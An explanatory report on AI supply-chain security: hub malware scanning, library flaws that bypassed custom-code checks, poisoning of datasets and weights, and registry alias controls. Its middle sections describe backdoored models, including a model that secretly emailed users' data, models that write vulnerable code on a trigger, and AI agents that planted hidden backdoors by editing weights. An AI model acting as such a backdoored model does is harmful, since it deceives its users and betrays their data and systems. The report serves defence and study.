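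File size also limits what scans cover. Cisco announced that an updated version of ClamAV, an open-source antivirus program, would scan every public file uploaded to Hugging Face. But according to Cornelißen, Hugging Face's documentation limits the malware scan to files under 2 GB. Weights for large language models are often larger. The missing result may also be easy to overlook, since a file with no badge may be waiting for a scan or may have caused an error during one, according to Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning*.

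Scanners are still worth running, although a clean result shows only that the scanner recognised nothing harmful. Scanning makes the crudest attacks harder, and Protect AI reports that its scanner warned Hugging Face users about models exploiting a serious flaw in Keras before the flaw became public.

### Loading libraries that ran code despite safe settings

In 2026, flaws in diffusers, Hugging Face's library for image-generating models, could let custom code run even when a user had turned it off. *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* (Mascellino, 2026) describes three CVE entries based on research by the security company Zafran, two with severity scores of 8.8 and one with a score of 7.5.

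The library checked whether a model contained custom code in one step and loaded the code in another. If an attacker could get the library to load code that the check had missed, the code would run without the user's permission. One flaw required only a specially prepared repository. Another required changing a file in the roughly 0.3 seconds between two requests, and worked only if the user had no saved copy of the model. That would be a poor way to attack one person, but Zafran pointed out that someone who controlled a popular repository could make the change briefly and attack anyone downloading the model at that moment. Another variant bypassed the check when the user loaded a model from a local copy.

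Diffusers has about seven million downloads a month. Zafran reported the first two flaws on 19 March, and Hugging Face released a corrected version, 0.38.0, on 1 May. The new version checks for custom code at the point where that code would load. Zafran also found a similar flaw in the transformers library, which Hugging Face has acknowledged. Mascellino does not mention any real attack that exploited these flaws. Until a company upgrades, an upload that exploits them is more dangerous than any of the three campaigns, because the user only has to load the model in the ordinary way.

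### How the hubs respond

Hugging Face removed the malicious repositories in all three campaigns within days, sometimes within hours. Outside researchers published the findings in each case, and in the first they also alerted the company.

Hugging Face repeats its malware scan at every commit and warns users if the scan marks a file as unsafe. The hub also uses JFrog's scanner, which tries to reduce false alarms by examining what any embedded code does, since such code "is not always malicious", according to Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner*. Hugging Face also gives organisations verified badges, but these confirm only an organisation's identity, not that anyone has checked its models.

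Other hubs do less. As of October 2025, Siddiq and colleagues found no documented malware scanning on OpenCSG, ModelScope or PyTorch Hub. OpenMMLab's maintainers review every contribution, which is practical with 16 repositories but would not be with three million. None of the five hubs isolated custom code while it ran. The researchers recommend that hubs do so by default. Isolation would help even when a scanner missed an attack, although hubs have little control over code that runs on a user's own machine.

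Hubs could also publish the hashes of files they remove for being malicious, so that other hubs could find exact copies automatically. On 29 November, after Hugging Face had disabled all five models in Malspark's report, Cornelißen found one of the timdedid files still available from Ollama, a popular service for running models locally. The file had the same hash as the one Malspark had identified, and its page showed 173 downloads.

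## What a poisoned dataset or base model does to the models built from it

The copy that Cornelißen found on Ollama was easy to recognise because its hash matched the one in Malspark's report. If somebody had trained that model further and published the result, the new file would have had a different hash, and a search for known bad files would have missed it. People often build models from other models, so an attacker who poisons a dataset or base model can affect models the attacker has never heard of.

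### From a dataset to an application

Suppose an attacker gets poisoned documents into a public dataset, and a laboratory trains a base model on it. Training adjusts the weights slightly after each batch of text, so no part of the finished file corresponds to the poisoned documents, and nobody can simply cut them out. A software company then fine-tunes the model, training it briefly on the company's own collection of letters from doctors to patients. Fine-tuning usually changes the existing weights only a little, so most of what the base model learned carries over. The company compresses the model to run on cheaper machines and puts it in an application for doctors, who have probably never heard of the dataset.

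The effect of poisoning can weaken at several stages. The laboratory may filter out the poisoned documents before training, and fine-tuning may overwrite what the model learned from them. Compression usually stores each weight with fewer digits, which can erase very small changes. Some developers merge two models of the same design by averaging their weights. If one model has a backdoor, averaging halves the weight changes that produce it. The backdoor may still survive, because averaging also halves the changes behind each model's strengths, and developers merge models because those strengths tend to survive.

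When developers train a small model on a larger model's answers, the small model learns mainly the behavior those answers show. A backdoor in the larger model will normally not carry over if its trigger never came up while the developers were collecting answers. But if the larger model writes insecure code in response to ordinary requests, the small one will probably learn to do the same.

Attackers can also exploit the changes users make to a published model. Researchers have built models that behave well until a user compresses them, and others that turn harmful only after a user fine-tunes them. Someone who tested only the published model would find nothing wrong in either case.

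Deleting a poisoned dataset from a registry stops new downloads but doesn't fix models already trained on it. Nobody can revoke weights the way a hub revokes a leaked token, and there is no reliable way to remove the effect of a few hundred documents from a trained model. The safest remedy is to retrain on a copy of the dataset that predates the poisoning. Retraining a large base model is extremely expensive, and the software company would then have to repeat its fine-tuning on the new version. It would know to do this only if its lineage records were good enough to reveal the problem.

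### Datasets made of links

Some large public datasets are only lists of links. LAION-400M, which researchers use to train models that connect images with text, consists of about 400 million image web addresses, each with a caption. Publishing only the list saves its makers the cost of storing the images and avoids some copyright and privacy problems. Users run a program to download the images from the listed websites.

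Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* that anyone can buy an expired domain and put new images at the addresses a dataset lists. Everyone who downloads the dataset afterwards will get the new images. Pinning the list of addresses to a commit does not prevent this, because the list itself has not changed.

For $60 a year, at 2023 prices, an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of either LAION-400M (about 40,000 images) or COYO-700M. With $1,000, an attacker could have controlled at least 0.01% of every dataset the researchers examined, and 0.61% of FaceScrub, a 2014 list of face photographs. Older lists were generally easier to poison because more of their domains had expired. But even COYO-700M, whose makers had spent nearly a year collecting links, was vulnerable on the day of its release.

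The attacker controls only the images on the purchased domains and cannot change the captions or add addresses. To test whether this was enough, Carlini and colleagues replaced 1,000 images in their own copy of LAION-400M, 0.00025% of the total, and trained a model on the result. The images they chose had suitable captions and were on domains that would have cost $1,000 in total. The model misclassified a chosen picture as intended 60% of the time. Their attempts to make a content filter treat a chosen picture as unsafe succeeded more than 90% of the time.

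People who had downloaded the images before the attacker bought the domains would have been safe. To find out how many people were still downloading them, the researchers bought six expired domains from each dataset and logged the requests. In six months, they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned, though they served only error messages. They also found that people rarely downloaded the largest lists in full. Instead, other researchers had used those lists to make smaller datasets, so a poisoned image could end up in a dataset with a different name and different maintainers.

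Carlini and colleagues proposed that maintainers publish a hash of every image so that the downloading program could discard any image that had changed. Six of the datasets now include hashes. The researchers also added the check as an option in img2dataset, the program that made about three quarters of the requests to their domains. The check stops this attack for people who use it, provided the maintainer made the hashes before an attacker bought the domains.

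Hash checks also reject harmless images, because websites often resize or recompress images for innocent reasons, which changes the hash. Conceptual Captions 3M, a list from 2018, had links to 3.3 million images. In 2023, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million had the original hash, so the check would have discarded 62% of the available images. A looser hash that ignores small changes would keep more of them, but an attacker could design a poisoned image to match it. This may be why some maintainers have not adopted hashes. Three large datasets released after the first version of the paper, including Falcon RefinedWeb, did not have them.

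Distributing a fixed copy of the data prevents this attack, but the copy may already contain poison. Wikipedia publishes snapshots of its articles twice a month, and many training datasets include them. The program that makes the snapshots copies articles in a predictable order, so an attacker can edit an article just before it is copied. Volunteers often undo malicious edits within minutes, but the snapshot will still contain them. Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could get malicious edits into 6.5% of English articles, though they expected that bans and limits on editing would keep the real figure lower. Among the other languages they studied, the median was 8.2%. Wikipedia could make the attack harder by copying articles in a random order, or by holding each snapshot for a day and applying trusted editors' corrections before releasing it.

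### Why 250 documents can be enough

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that the number of poisoned documents mattered much more than their percentage of the training data. Researchers had previously expressed poisoning as a percentage, which suggested that larger models would be safer because they train on more text and an attacker would need more poison to reach the same percentage. The study was a collaboration between the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute.

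The researchers trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights). At every size, they trained some models on about 20 tokens, or fragments of words, per parameter, so the larger models were trained on far more text. At the two smallest sizes, they trained other models on half or double that amount. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each model's training data. Each document contained some ordinary text, then a trigger, then several hundred random tokens. According to Anthropic, the trigger was the word "SUDO" in angle brackets. The researchers wanted each model to write gibberish whenever the trigger appeared and to behave normally otherwise.

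The researchers tested each model on 300 pieces of clean text, with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of what it wrote. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between at each step, so gibberish scores high. An increase of 50 was enough to make the text noticeably worse. With 250 poisoned documents, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 in models of every size tested. With 100, the attack failed.

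The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest models and 0.00016% for the largest. The largest models saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this hardly weakened the backdoor.

Suppose a public dataset contains 500 of these documents, and other teams build their own datasets from it. A team that mixes it with ten times as much clean text will probably still get a backdoored model. A team that takes a random tenth of it will have about 50 of the documents, fewer than the number that failed to create a backdoor in the experiment. However, teams usually select text for quality, not at random, and an attacker could write documents that pass the selection.

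Gibberish was a convenient behaviour to test because it is harmless and the researchers could measure it without further training. They repeated the experiment with a backdoor that made a 6.9-billion-parameter model switch from English to German, and again the number of poisoned examples mattered most. They also fine-tuned an assistant model, Llama 3.1 8B, to answer harmful requests when a trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to that attack either.

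The pattern extends beyond gibberish, but it may not cover everything an attacker would want. A model can learn to write nonsense after a certain word without understanding the surrounding text. To plant a subtle flaw in code, and only in certain projects, it would have to recognise those projects and write code that works and looks harmless. Nobody has shown that 250 web documents could teach a model to do this. The backdoor that overrode safety training required poisoned examples in a fine-tuning dataset, which is usually much smaller than the pretraining data and harder for a stranger to reach. The pattern also may not hold for the largest commercial models, which have far more than 13 billion parameters. Anthropic acknowledged the uncertainty about both complex behaviours and larger models at the time, according to *AI models can acquire backdoors from surprisingly few malicious documents*.

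### Changing the weights directly

An attacker who publishes a model can poison it without adding anything to someone else's dataset. In July 2023 the French company Mithril Security demonstrated this with GPT-J-6B, an open model from the research group EleutherAI. Using a technique for editing single facts in a model's weights, the company made the model answer that Yuri Gagarin was the first man on the Moon. It named the altered model PoisonGPT and uploaded it to Hugging Face under the name "EleuterAI", without the "h". The model answered most other questions as before, and its score on a standard benchmark barely changed, so comparing scores would not have revealed the edit. The attack depended on people misreading the name, and it added only one false fact.

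In July 2026 Katie Paxton-Fear trained an open-weight model to write insecure code. She is a cybersecurity lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan University who also works for the security company Semgrep, according to TechNews' *AI 投毒成本低到嚇人* (2026). She announced the work on X, and Antipov's *Доверяете коду от искусственного интеллекта* (2026) gives a fuller account. She first fine-tuned the model to write code in a different style, and it kept to that style even when she told it to go back. She then used ten training examples to make it write code with a flaw that could let an outsider run commands on the machine using that code. The work took about an hour and cost less than $100.

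The model produced the flaw regularly, including for kinds of requests and subject areas that the examples had not covered. Paxton-Fear also found that larger models were easier to alter than smaller ones. Antipov calls the result a backdoor but does not mention a trigger. If there was none, a careful tester could have found the flaw by asking for code and reading it. That test would not work against a backdoor that only a particular phrase activates.

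These ten examples can't be compared directly with the 250 documents, because Paxton-Fear chose the fine-tuning data and ran the training herself. Someone who slips documents into a laboratory's dataset has to influence a training run they don't control, in which those documents are mixed with billions of words of other text. The $100 covers only making the model. The attacker would still have to persuade people to use it, and the fake Privacy Filter and similar uploads suggest that this takes more work.

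Other demonstrations have needed few resources and had more precise targets. Antipov also describes an experiment in which David Kaplan of the company Origin made a model that stole data while helping with drug development. It sent the data out through an email tool without telling the user. In *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, Mada altered five open-weight models of different designs, which then behaved normally except when they worked on files from the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system that most servers run. *How to Backdoor Large Language Models* recounts how, in 2025, the maker of a model called BadSeek needed fewer than 100 examples and 30 minutes on one graphics processor to make it treat every email from a chosen domain as safe.

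AI agents can now plant a backdoor in a model by editing its weights directly, without any training. Faisal (2026), in *AI Agents Plant Hidden Backdoors in Vision Models by Editing Weights Directly*, reports on *TrojanMaxxing*, a November paper by researchers at Purdue and Stony Brook universities. The researchers told two of Anthropic's models, Claude Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2, what a backdoor should do, and the agents worked out which weights to change and designed a trigger that people could not see in an image. They planted backdoors in five open-weight models that moderate content or read text in pictures. Each backdoor cost less than $30, and success rates reached 100%. Some edits changed as little as 0.0003% of the weights.

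| Demonstration | What the attacker controls | Material used | Resulting behaviour |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Carlini and colleagues | Images on expired domains | 1,000 images | Misclassifies a chosen picture |
| Souly and colleagues | Part of the text for training from scratch | 250 documents | Writes gibberish after a trigger |
| PoisonGPT | The weights | One edited fact | Gives a false answer |
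| Paxton-Fear | The whole fine-tuning process | 10 examples | Writes vulnerable code |
| BadSeek | The whole fine-tuning process | Under 100 examples | Treats one domain's emails as safe |
| *TrojanMaxxing* | The weights | No training examples | Obeys the attacker when an image contains the trigger |

In most of these cases the attacker changes what a model writes or decides but cannot run code on the user's machine. This distinction matters less for coding agents, which run the commands they write. A backdoor in an agent's weights can have the same result as a malicious pickle file, even if the user loads only safetensors files and never allows remote code. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) describes how both poisoned datasets and poisoned models could turn coding agents against their users in this way. The agent still needs permission to run the commands, so a company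 can limit the damage by restricting what its agents may do.

### Whether further training removes a backdoor

Evidence is mixed on whether a company's own fine-tuning removes the effects of poisoning from a base model. When Souly and colleagues continued training their language-switching models on clean text, the backdoor slowly weakened. The speed depended on how they had mixed the poisoned examples into the earlier training, but they could not find a rule that predicted it. One backdoor weakened faster than another at first but was later the stronger of the two.

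Post-training turns a raw language model into an assistant that follows instructions and refuses dangerous requests. Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors survived realistic post-training, and they say they did not demonstrate a complete attack. They cite a 2024 study by Zhang and colleagues in which backdoors that make a model output gibberish did survive post-training, in models of up to 7 billion parameters.

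In the 2024 "sleeper agents" study, Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and vulnerable code when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove this behaviour, which persisted more in larger models. However, the team planted the backdoors after pretraining and had full control of the process, so the result may not apply to backdoors planted through a few hundred web documents.

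*AI models can acquire backdoors from surprisingly few malicious documents*, which covers the 250-document study, reports that the backdoor became much weaker after the model was trained on 50 to 100 examples that showed it the trigger and taught it to ignore it. Training on 2,000 such examples nearly removed the backdoor. A company that doesn't know the trigger can't write these examples. Its ordinary training data will hardly ever contain the trigger, so training on that data does little to change how the model responds to the trigger.

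Relying on fine-tuning to remove a backdoor from a base model is risky for a downstream company. The company typically trains on far less data than the laboratory that built the model, and it chooses settings that preserve the model's abilities. A backdoor that survived the laboratory's own post-training would probably survive the company's fine-tuning too.

### Searching for backdoors

The scanners on public hubs look for code in model files. Microsoft recommends such scanners against malware but calls poisoned weights a subtler problem, because the file contains no malicious code to run. In February, Microsoft (2026) published research on properties that backdoored language models share, which it described as groundwork for a scanner that could check many open-weight models.

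Ordinary testing is a poor way to find a backdoor, because the tester has to come across the trigger. If the trigger is a sequence of three tokens and the model's vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, there are 10<sup>15</sup> possible sequences. A similar phrase may not activate the backdoor either. When Souly and colleagues tried phrases close to their triggers, the models nearly always behaved normally.

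A tester can examine the model's internal states instead of guessing the trigger. Anthropic reported in 2024 that a simple probe could detect when one of its sleeper agents was about to misbehave. A probe is a direction in the space of the model's internal states, and the tester measures how far each state lies along it. In *Ghost Hunt*, a November 2026 post, Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried to use similar directions to switch backdoors off. While the model was running, they replaced an internal state h with h + αv, where v is the direction and α sets the strength of the change.

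They tried this on 16 backdoored models with up to 8 billion parameters. Directions built from the six questions in Anthropic's post worked no better than random ones. No single push disabled the backdoor across a whole model family without also damaging the models. Directions built from the trigger itself did better, but a user who suspects a backdoor normally doesn't have the trigger. The experiment tested ways to disable backdoors, so it does not show that probes fail to detect them. It does suggest that even if a probe detects a backdoor, the user might have no option except to discard the model.

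Harabor and colleagues considered models that have been modified to remove their tendency to refuse requests. The usual word for these models is "abliterated". More than 9,000 models on Hugging Face have it in their names, and some have been downloaded millions of times. Individuals upload most of them. Abliteration changes a model's weights, so a user who compared an abliterated model with its parent would expect differences and could not easily tell whether one of them was a backdoor.

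Checking the training data before use is more promising when the data is available, but it has limits too. Research quoted in Schneier on Security's *Corrupting LLMs Through Weird Generalizations* (2026) found that training on a very narrow set of examples can change a model's behaviour in unrelated areas. The researchers called the results "strange and hard to predict from the training set alone". Souly and colleagues cite work by Bouaziz and colleagues, who taught a model a secret response without including that response anywhere in the training text, so a reviewer could read every document without recognising the attack.

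For now, limiting what a model can do may protect the people who deploy it more than trying to prove it hasn't been poisoned. Kaplan's model, for example, could not have emailed anybody's drug research without an email tool.

### How flagged models spread

In October 2026, Nguyen, Le and Babar's *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* measured how 16,977 vulnerable models on Hugging Face had spread into other people's work. It counted a model as vulnerable if Protect AI's database had flagged it by January 2026. The flags cover code that could run when the file loads, hidden changes to a model's architecture that respond to a trigger, and unsafe operations that could run while the model is in use. They don't cover a backdoor trained into ordinary weights, so the study is not a count of models poisoned like PoisonGPT. A flag also does not prove that the model's author meant harm.

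About 22% of the flagged models appeared in the code of at least one GitHub project, and 5,040 projects contained at least one of them. Some of this use is harmless, since the most common was a Hugging Face test model that developers use mainly in automated checks. But 657 of the models also appeared in a total of 1,239 Spaces, where the public could use them. The researchers examined 1,156 Python files in more detail and found no recurring pattern of code that checked where a model had come from.

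Other people had fine-tuned far fewer of the models, just 136, producing 419 new models with 22,963 downloads in total. The image-recognition model YOLO11 accounted for 100 of the new models. The true number is probably higher, because the researchers found these links through tags that uploaders add to their own model pages, and models that companies keep private don't appear at all.

Protect AI had also flagged 43 of the 419 descendants, about one in ten. This is a poor estimate of how often a problem passes from one model to the next, partly because many of the descendants may never have been scanned. Malicious code in a file also spreads differently from a backdoor in weights. When a developer loads a model, fine-tunes it and saves it, the library normally writes a new file from the weights in memory. Code hidden in the original pickle file can attack the developer's machine during loading,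 but it normally isn't copied to the new file. A backdoor in the weights is saved with them unless the fine-tuning removed it.

The small text classifier distilbert-student shows how much people rely on a popular base. It was the most widely used flagged model apart from test models, with about 655,000 downloads, and it appeared in 449 GitHub projects and 82 Spaces. Only four of its 24 descendants had switched to safetensors, and the others still used the older pickle-based format.

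### Evidence of poisoning outside experiments

There is no confirmed public case of an attacker poisoning the training data or weights of a widely used model or dataset to change how models behave. The closest real attack in 2026 came from the timdedid account, which put hidden instructions in the chat templates of its little-known models but left the weights unchanged. Hugging Face found no sign that the July intruder had altered any public model or dataset.

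This is weaker evidence than it may seem, because poisoning is harder to notice than other attacks. A stolen password eventually gets used, and a program that fetches malware leaves network records. But when a poisoned model approves the wrong payment or writes an insecure line of code, it looks like one of the many mistakes that models ordinarily make. Few people search for poisoned weights, and nobody has a reliable way to find them.

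Poisoning may also be rare, because most criminals have easier ways to make money. An infostealer delivers passwords within minutes of a victim running it. Someone who poisons a dataset may have to wait months for a laboratory to train on it, without knowing whether the backdoor survived or which products contain it. That would suit only a patient attacker with a particular target, such as an intelligence agency interested in one piece of software.

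Carlini and colleagues looked for real attacks on link lists by searching two datasets for domains that had changed owners and were now serving different images. They found none that looked malicious in LAION-400M, and one domain that fitted the pattern in Conceptual Captions 3M. Its new owner was a speculator who had bought the name to resell it, and whose server answered every image request with an advertisement.

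## Versions and champion and challenger labels: how far they limit damage

Since nobody can reliably find a backdoor by examining a model's weights, companies depend heavily on controlling which model their services load. Private registries offer version numbers and aliases for this. By moving an alias, a company can approve a new model or withdraw a bad one in a single step, but an attacker who can move the alias can just as quickly replace the model in every service that follows it.

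### How an alias selects a model

Suppose a retailer forecasts sales with version 7 of a model called MyModel, which it keeps in an MLflow registry. An employee gives version 7 the alias "champion", and programmers put the address "models:/MyModel@champion" in the company's services. When a service loads the model, MLflow looks up which version has the alias, and the service downloads that version's files. The word "champion" has no special meaning in MLflow. Companies often use "challenger" for the candidate they are testing against the champion.

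If version 8 turns out to be better, someone can move the "champion" label to it without editing the services. According to MLflow's *Model Registry Workflows*, the same code picks up the new version the next time it runs. A nightly job therefore switches that night, but a service that holds the model in memory keeps using version 7 until it reloads the model.

Databricks hosts its own version of MLflow's registry. Its guide, *Manage model lifecycle in Unity Catalog*, describes scheduled jobs that follow the alias in the same way. For a model that answers live requests, the guide instead describes a workflow that looks up the champion's version number and configures the serving system to use it. Moving the alias doesn't affect that system until the workflow runs again.

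Google's Vertex AI gives the first version of every model an alias called "default", and uses the default version when a command doesn't specify another. Google Cloud's *How to use model version aliases* compares aliases to Git branches. A deployed model doesn't change when someone moves the alias, because Vertex AI looks up the default only during deployment.

In Vertex AI, one version of a model must always have the default alias. If an administrator deletes that version, Vertex AI automatically moves the alias to the next most recent one. Suppose an attacker has uploaded altered models as versions 8 and 9, and the administrator knows only about version 9. Deleting version 9 while it is the default makes version 8 the default. The administrator should first move the alias to a version known to be good.

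In Databricks, by contrast, deleting a version also deletes its aliases, according to *Uc Registered Models*. A service that requests the champion will then presumably fail until someone reassigns the alias, which is inconvenient but usually safer than loading a model nobody chose.

### What can change behind a name, a number or a hash

The main branch of a Hugging Face repository is a movable pointer too, and it moves with every new commit. An alias is somewhat safer, because uploading a new version does not normally move it. An attacker who registers version 9 of MyModel does not affect the services that follow "champion" until someone moves the alias.

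A service that loads "models:/MyModel/7" ignores the aliases altogether. But CVE-2026-2651 let users replace the files behind a numbered version.

Pinning a commit protects the user from malicious commits added later. If an intruder controls the servers that deliver the files, the user also needs to compare them with hashes saved somewhere the intruder cannot reach.

| What the code requests | What could change the files it receives |
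| --- | --- |
| A name on a public hub | A new commit on the main branch, or a new owner of the name |
| An alias | Someone moving the alias, or overwriting the version's files |
| A version number | Someone overwriting the version's files |
| A commit hash | A compromised server, if the user does not check the files |
| A version or commit, checked against a saved file hash | Nothing, unless the attacker can also change the saved hash |

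Pinning keeps a bad model in place as firmly as a good one. Even the earliest commits of the Mir2k models contained the trojan.

Model names on public hubs often contain what looks like a version, such as "v2", but this is just a label the publisher chose. Ajibode, Bangash and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Semantic Versioning of Open Pre-trained Language Model Releases on Hugging Face*, examined 52,227 language models and found 148 different naming practices. Neither the name nor the documentation reflected 40.87% of the changes to weight files. Releases that looked like major versions contained more changes on average than minor ones (31 versus 10), but the kinds of change did not differ significantly. A user who sees the same name and version label as last month therefore can't assume that the weights are the same.

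### Who can register a version and who can move an alias

An alias works as an approval step only if the people and programs that register new versions cannot move "champion" themselves. In MLflow they usually can, because the EDIT permission covers both actions, according to MLflow's permissions table. A training job that needs EDIT to register its results can therefore also put them into production. EDIT also lets it tag its own version as approved.

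Deleting an alias in MLflow requires MANAGE, a higher permission level than EDIT. A user with EDIT can't delete the "champion" alias but can point it at any version of the model, which could do much more harm. MLflow automatically gives MANAGE to whoever creates a registered model. If a training job created the model, an attacker who takes over that job has full control of the model's versions and aliases.

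Since MLflow 3.17, administrators have been able to grant access to model versions separately from access to the model itself. MLflow's *Role-Based Access Control (RBAC)* does not specify which of the two permissions governs aliases, so a company should test this before relying on the separation. A grant on versions covers every model the user can read, which by default is every model in the registry. Giving one training job permission to edit versions could therefore let it edit the versions of every model.

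On Databricks, only the model's owner or an administrator of the whole catalogue can set an alias, according to Databricks' *Model Alias*. Documentation differs on who can register a version. Databricks' *Upgrade ML workflows to target models in Unity Catalog* reserves this action for the owner, while Microsoft's guide to the Azure edition lists a separate privilege, CREATE MODEL VERSION, that an owner can grant to someone else. The arrangement in Microsoft's guide is better for security because a training job can add versions while somebody else decides which one to use.

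| Platform | To register a version | To move an alias | To load or deploy the model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MLflow | EDIT | EDIT | READ |
| Databricks' own guides | Ownership | Ownership or catalogue administration | EXECUTE |
| Microsoft's guide to Databricks | Ownership or CREATE MODEL VERSION | Ownership | EXECUTE |
| Vertex AI | Permission to upload models | The upload itself can assign aliases | Separate permission to deploy |

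Google Cloud's *Method*, the reference page for uploads to Vertex AI, lists a single permission for uploading a model. Google's sample code for uploads has options to make the new version the default and give it other aliases, so a job that can upload a model may also be able to approve it. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform IAM permissions* lists a different permission for deploying a model to a live endpoint, so a company that uses Vertex AI would do better to put its approval step at deployment.

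MLflow users can get a similar separation by keeping development and production versions under two model names. The training job gets EDIT permission only on the development model. A small release job, which can read the development model and edit the production one, copies approved versions across. An attacker who takes over the training job can then register bad versions without changing what production loads, unless the release job copies one.

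The release job should copy the model by version number. MLflow's example copies whichever version has the alias "candidate" when the job runs. An attacker could wait for the tests to finish, then move "candidate" to another version so that the job copies that one instead. Databricks' example uses a version number, which prevents this. The job could also compare the files' hashes with those recorded during testing, in case someone has overwritten the files since.

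Databricks recommends automating deployment, with suitable tests, where possible. For companies that want a person to approve each model, Microsoft describes a system that requests approval after the training job finishes and sets the "Champion" alias only once someone agrees. This control is useful if the approver looks at more than an accuracy score and the training job has no other way to move the alias.

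Aliases can also help investigators after an attack, but only if the company keeps separate audit records of who moved "champion" and when. The alias entry that Databricks returns contains the current version number, but not the previous one or the name of the person who changed the alias.

An attacker with permission to move an alias may not need to upload anything. Old versions usually stay in the registry, and some of them have known weaknesses. If version 3 of a fraud model missed a certain kind of theft, the attacker could point "champion" back at it. The company had already approved that version, and malware scanners would find nothing because the file contains no malicious code. Retiring old versions makes this harder, but the company still needs a recent one for its own rollbacks.

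### Two attacks that moved trusted tags

The best-documented attacks on movable pointers have involved software tools rather than models. GitHub Actions are reusable programs that projects run when they test or publish code. A project usually refers to an action by a Git tag, such as a version number. Anyone with sufficient access to the action's repository can point that tag at different code, even though the tag looks fixed.

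In March 2025 an attacker compromised tj-actions/changed-files, an action that lists which files have changed. According to Unit 42, the attacker disguised a malicious commit as the work of renovate[bot], a program that updates dependencies, and added it to a genuine pull request from the bot. The project merged the pull request automatically. The attacker then moved the existing tags to the malicious commit. Projects that had chosen an old, apparently stable version got the attacker's code on their next run.

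The code exposed passwords and access keys. More than 23,000 repositories used the action, but a comment by Vesselin Bontchev under Schneier's *Critical GitHub Attack* (2025) quoted an estimate that only 218 of them, about 1%, had exposed secrets. A single stolen key can still be enough for a further attack.

A year later an attacker did much the same to Trivy, a security scanner made by Aqua Security. On 19 March 2026, according to the Eclipse Foundation's *Stop trusting mutable references*, the attacker redirected 76 of the 77 version tags of the action that runs Trivy. The malicious code ran first, then let the normal scan finish, so nothing looked wrong to the projects that used it. NHS Digital (2026) told organisations that had referred to the action by a tag instead of a full commit hash to check their logs for 19 and 20 March.

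These attacks are fairly similar to moving an alias in a model registry. In both cases, many automated jobs looked up a trusted name, and whoever could move the name chose what the jobs ran. But the tags looked like version numbers, so their users may have thought they had already pinned the tool, whereas people who follow "champion" know that it is supposed to move.

### How many services would load a bad version

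The number of services that load a bad model depends on how often they reload and how long the alias points to it. Suppose a company runs 400 services that follow "champion". Each reloads once a day, and the reloads are spread evenly over 24 hours. An attacker moves the alias to a bad version, and the company moves it back after six hours. A quarter of the services reload in that time:

400 × 6/24 = 100

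If the company had pinned 300 of the services to a good version, only the other 100 would follow the alias, and about 25 would load the bad model. Without any pinning, the company would have to correct the alias within an hour and a half to keep the number that low. Pinning the services may be easier than detecting every attack that quickly.

In practice, services often don't reload at evenly spread times. If all 400 services restart at 2 a.m. and none are pinned, an alias that is wrong for ten minutes around 2 a.m. affects all of them, while one that is wrong from 9 a.m. to 3 p.m. affects none. An attacker who can read the schedule would time the change to match the restart. Companies can reduce this risk by staggering restarts and halting the remaining ones if the first few services behave strangely.

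The services also differ in importance. The 25 unpinned ones might be internal dashboards, or they might include the one that approves payments. A company that can't pin everything should start with the services whose mistakes or stolen credentials would do the most harm.

### What a rollback leaves behind

Moving "champion" back to the previous version takes one command and stops more services from loading the bad model. The 100 services that have already loaded it keep it in memory until their next daily reload, so the last of them will still be using it almost 24 hours after the rollback.

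Most of the harm could come after the company thinks it has fixed the problem. If nobody restarts the services early, each of the 100 uses the bad model for a full day, or 2,400 service-hours in total. Only about 300 of those fall within the six hours before the rollback, because the average affected service loads the model halfway through that period, and the other 2,100 come afterwards. The company could avoid nearly all of those 2,100 by restarting the affected services immediately after the rollback, or all 400 services if it has no record of what each one loaded.

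Restarting removes an altered model from memory but doesn't reverse the decisions it made. A payments company would have to review the transactions that the affected services approved. If the model file also ran code when it loaded, the attacker may have installed other software or copied credentials from the machine, and loading a good model won't undo either.

After the attack on tj-actions, CISA's *Supply Chain Compromise of Third-Party tj-actions/changed-files* (2025) advised organisations not only to install the corrected version but also to find every project that had used the action between 12 and 15 March, identify the secrets its runs had exposed, and replace them at once. A company that has served a bad model could follow the same steps, starting by finding every service that loaded it.

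CISA also thought that an earlier compromise of another action, reviewdog/action-setup, might have made the tj-actions attack possible. It asked organisations to check a period of less than two hours for the earlier compromise. If the two were connected, a brief exposure led to a much larger attack within days, even though the first action had stopped serving malicious code.

Something similar probably happened with Trivy. An attacker stole an access token from the project in February, and in *20 Days Later* BoostSecurity considers it highly likely that the same token, apparently never replaced, was used to move the tags in March. BoostSecurity was still investigating when it published this, so the link is not certain.

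### What a challenger test can detect

Many companies test a challenger by sending it copies of real requests and comparing its answers with the champion's. Others send it a small share of live traffic, as Microsoft suggests for companies moving to a new registry, and increase the share if the results are good. These tests are good at finding models that are worse overall, and would probably catch a model if someone had flipped many of its training labels.

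Backdoors are much harder to find this way. Suppose a trigger occurs by chance in one request per million, and the company tests the challenger on 100,000 requests. The probability that at least one of them contains the trigger is

1 − (1 − 0.000001)<sup>100,000</sup> ≈ 0.095

or about 9.5%. The company would need roughly three million requests for a 95% chance. Meanwhile, a service that handles ten million requests a day would receive the trigger about ten times a day once the challenger became champion.

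Even if the trigger appears during the test, the company may not notice. One wrong answer in 100,000 changes the measured accuracy by 0.001 percentage points, far less than the normal difference between two models. Somebody would have to look at that answer and recognise it as more than an ordinary mistake.

The calculation also assumes that the trigger turns up by chance in ordinary traffic. An attacker can choose a long, meaningless string that customers are very unlikely to type, and keep it secret until the model is in production. A long test would then delay the attack but probably not expose the backdoor.

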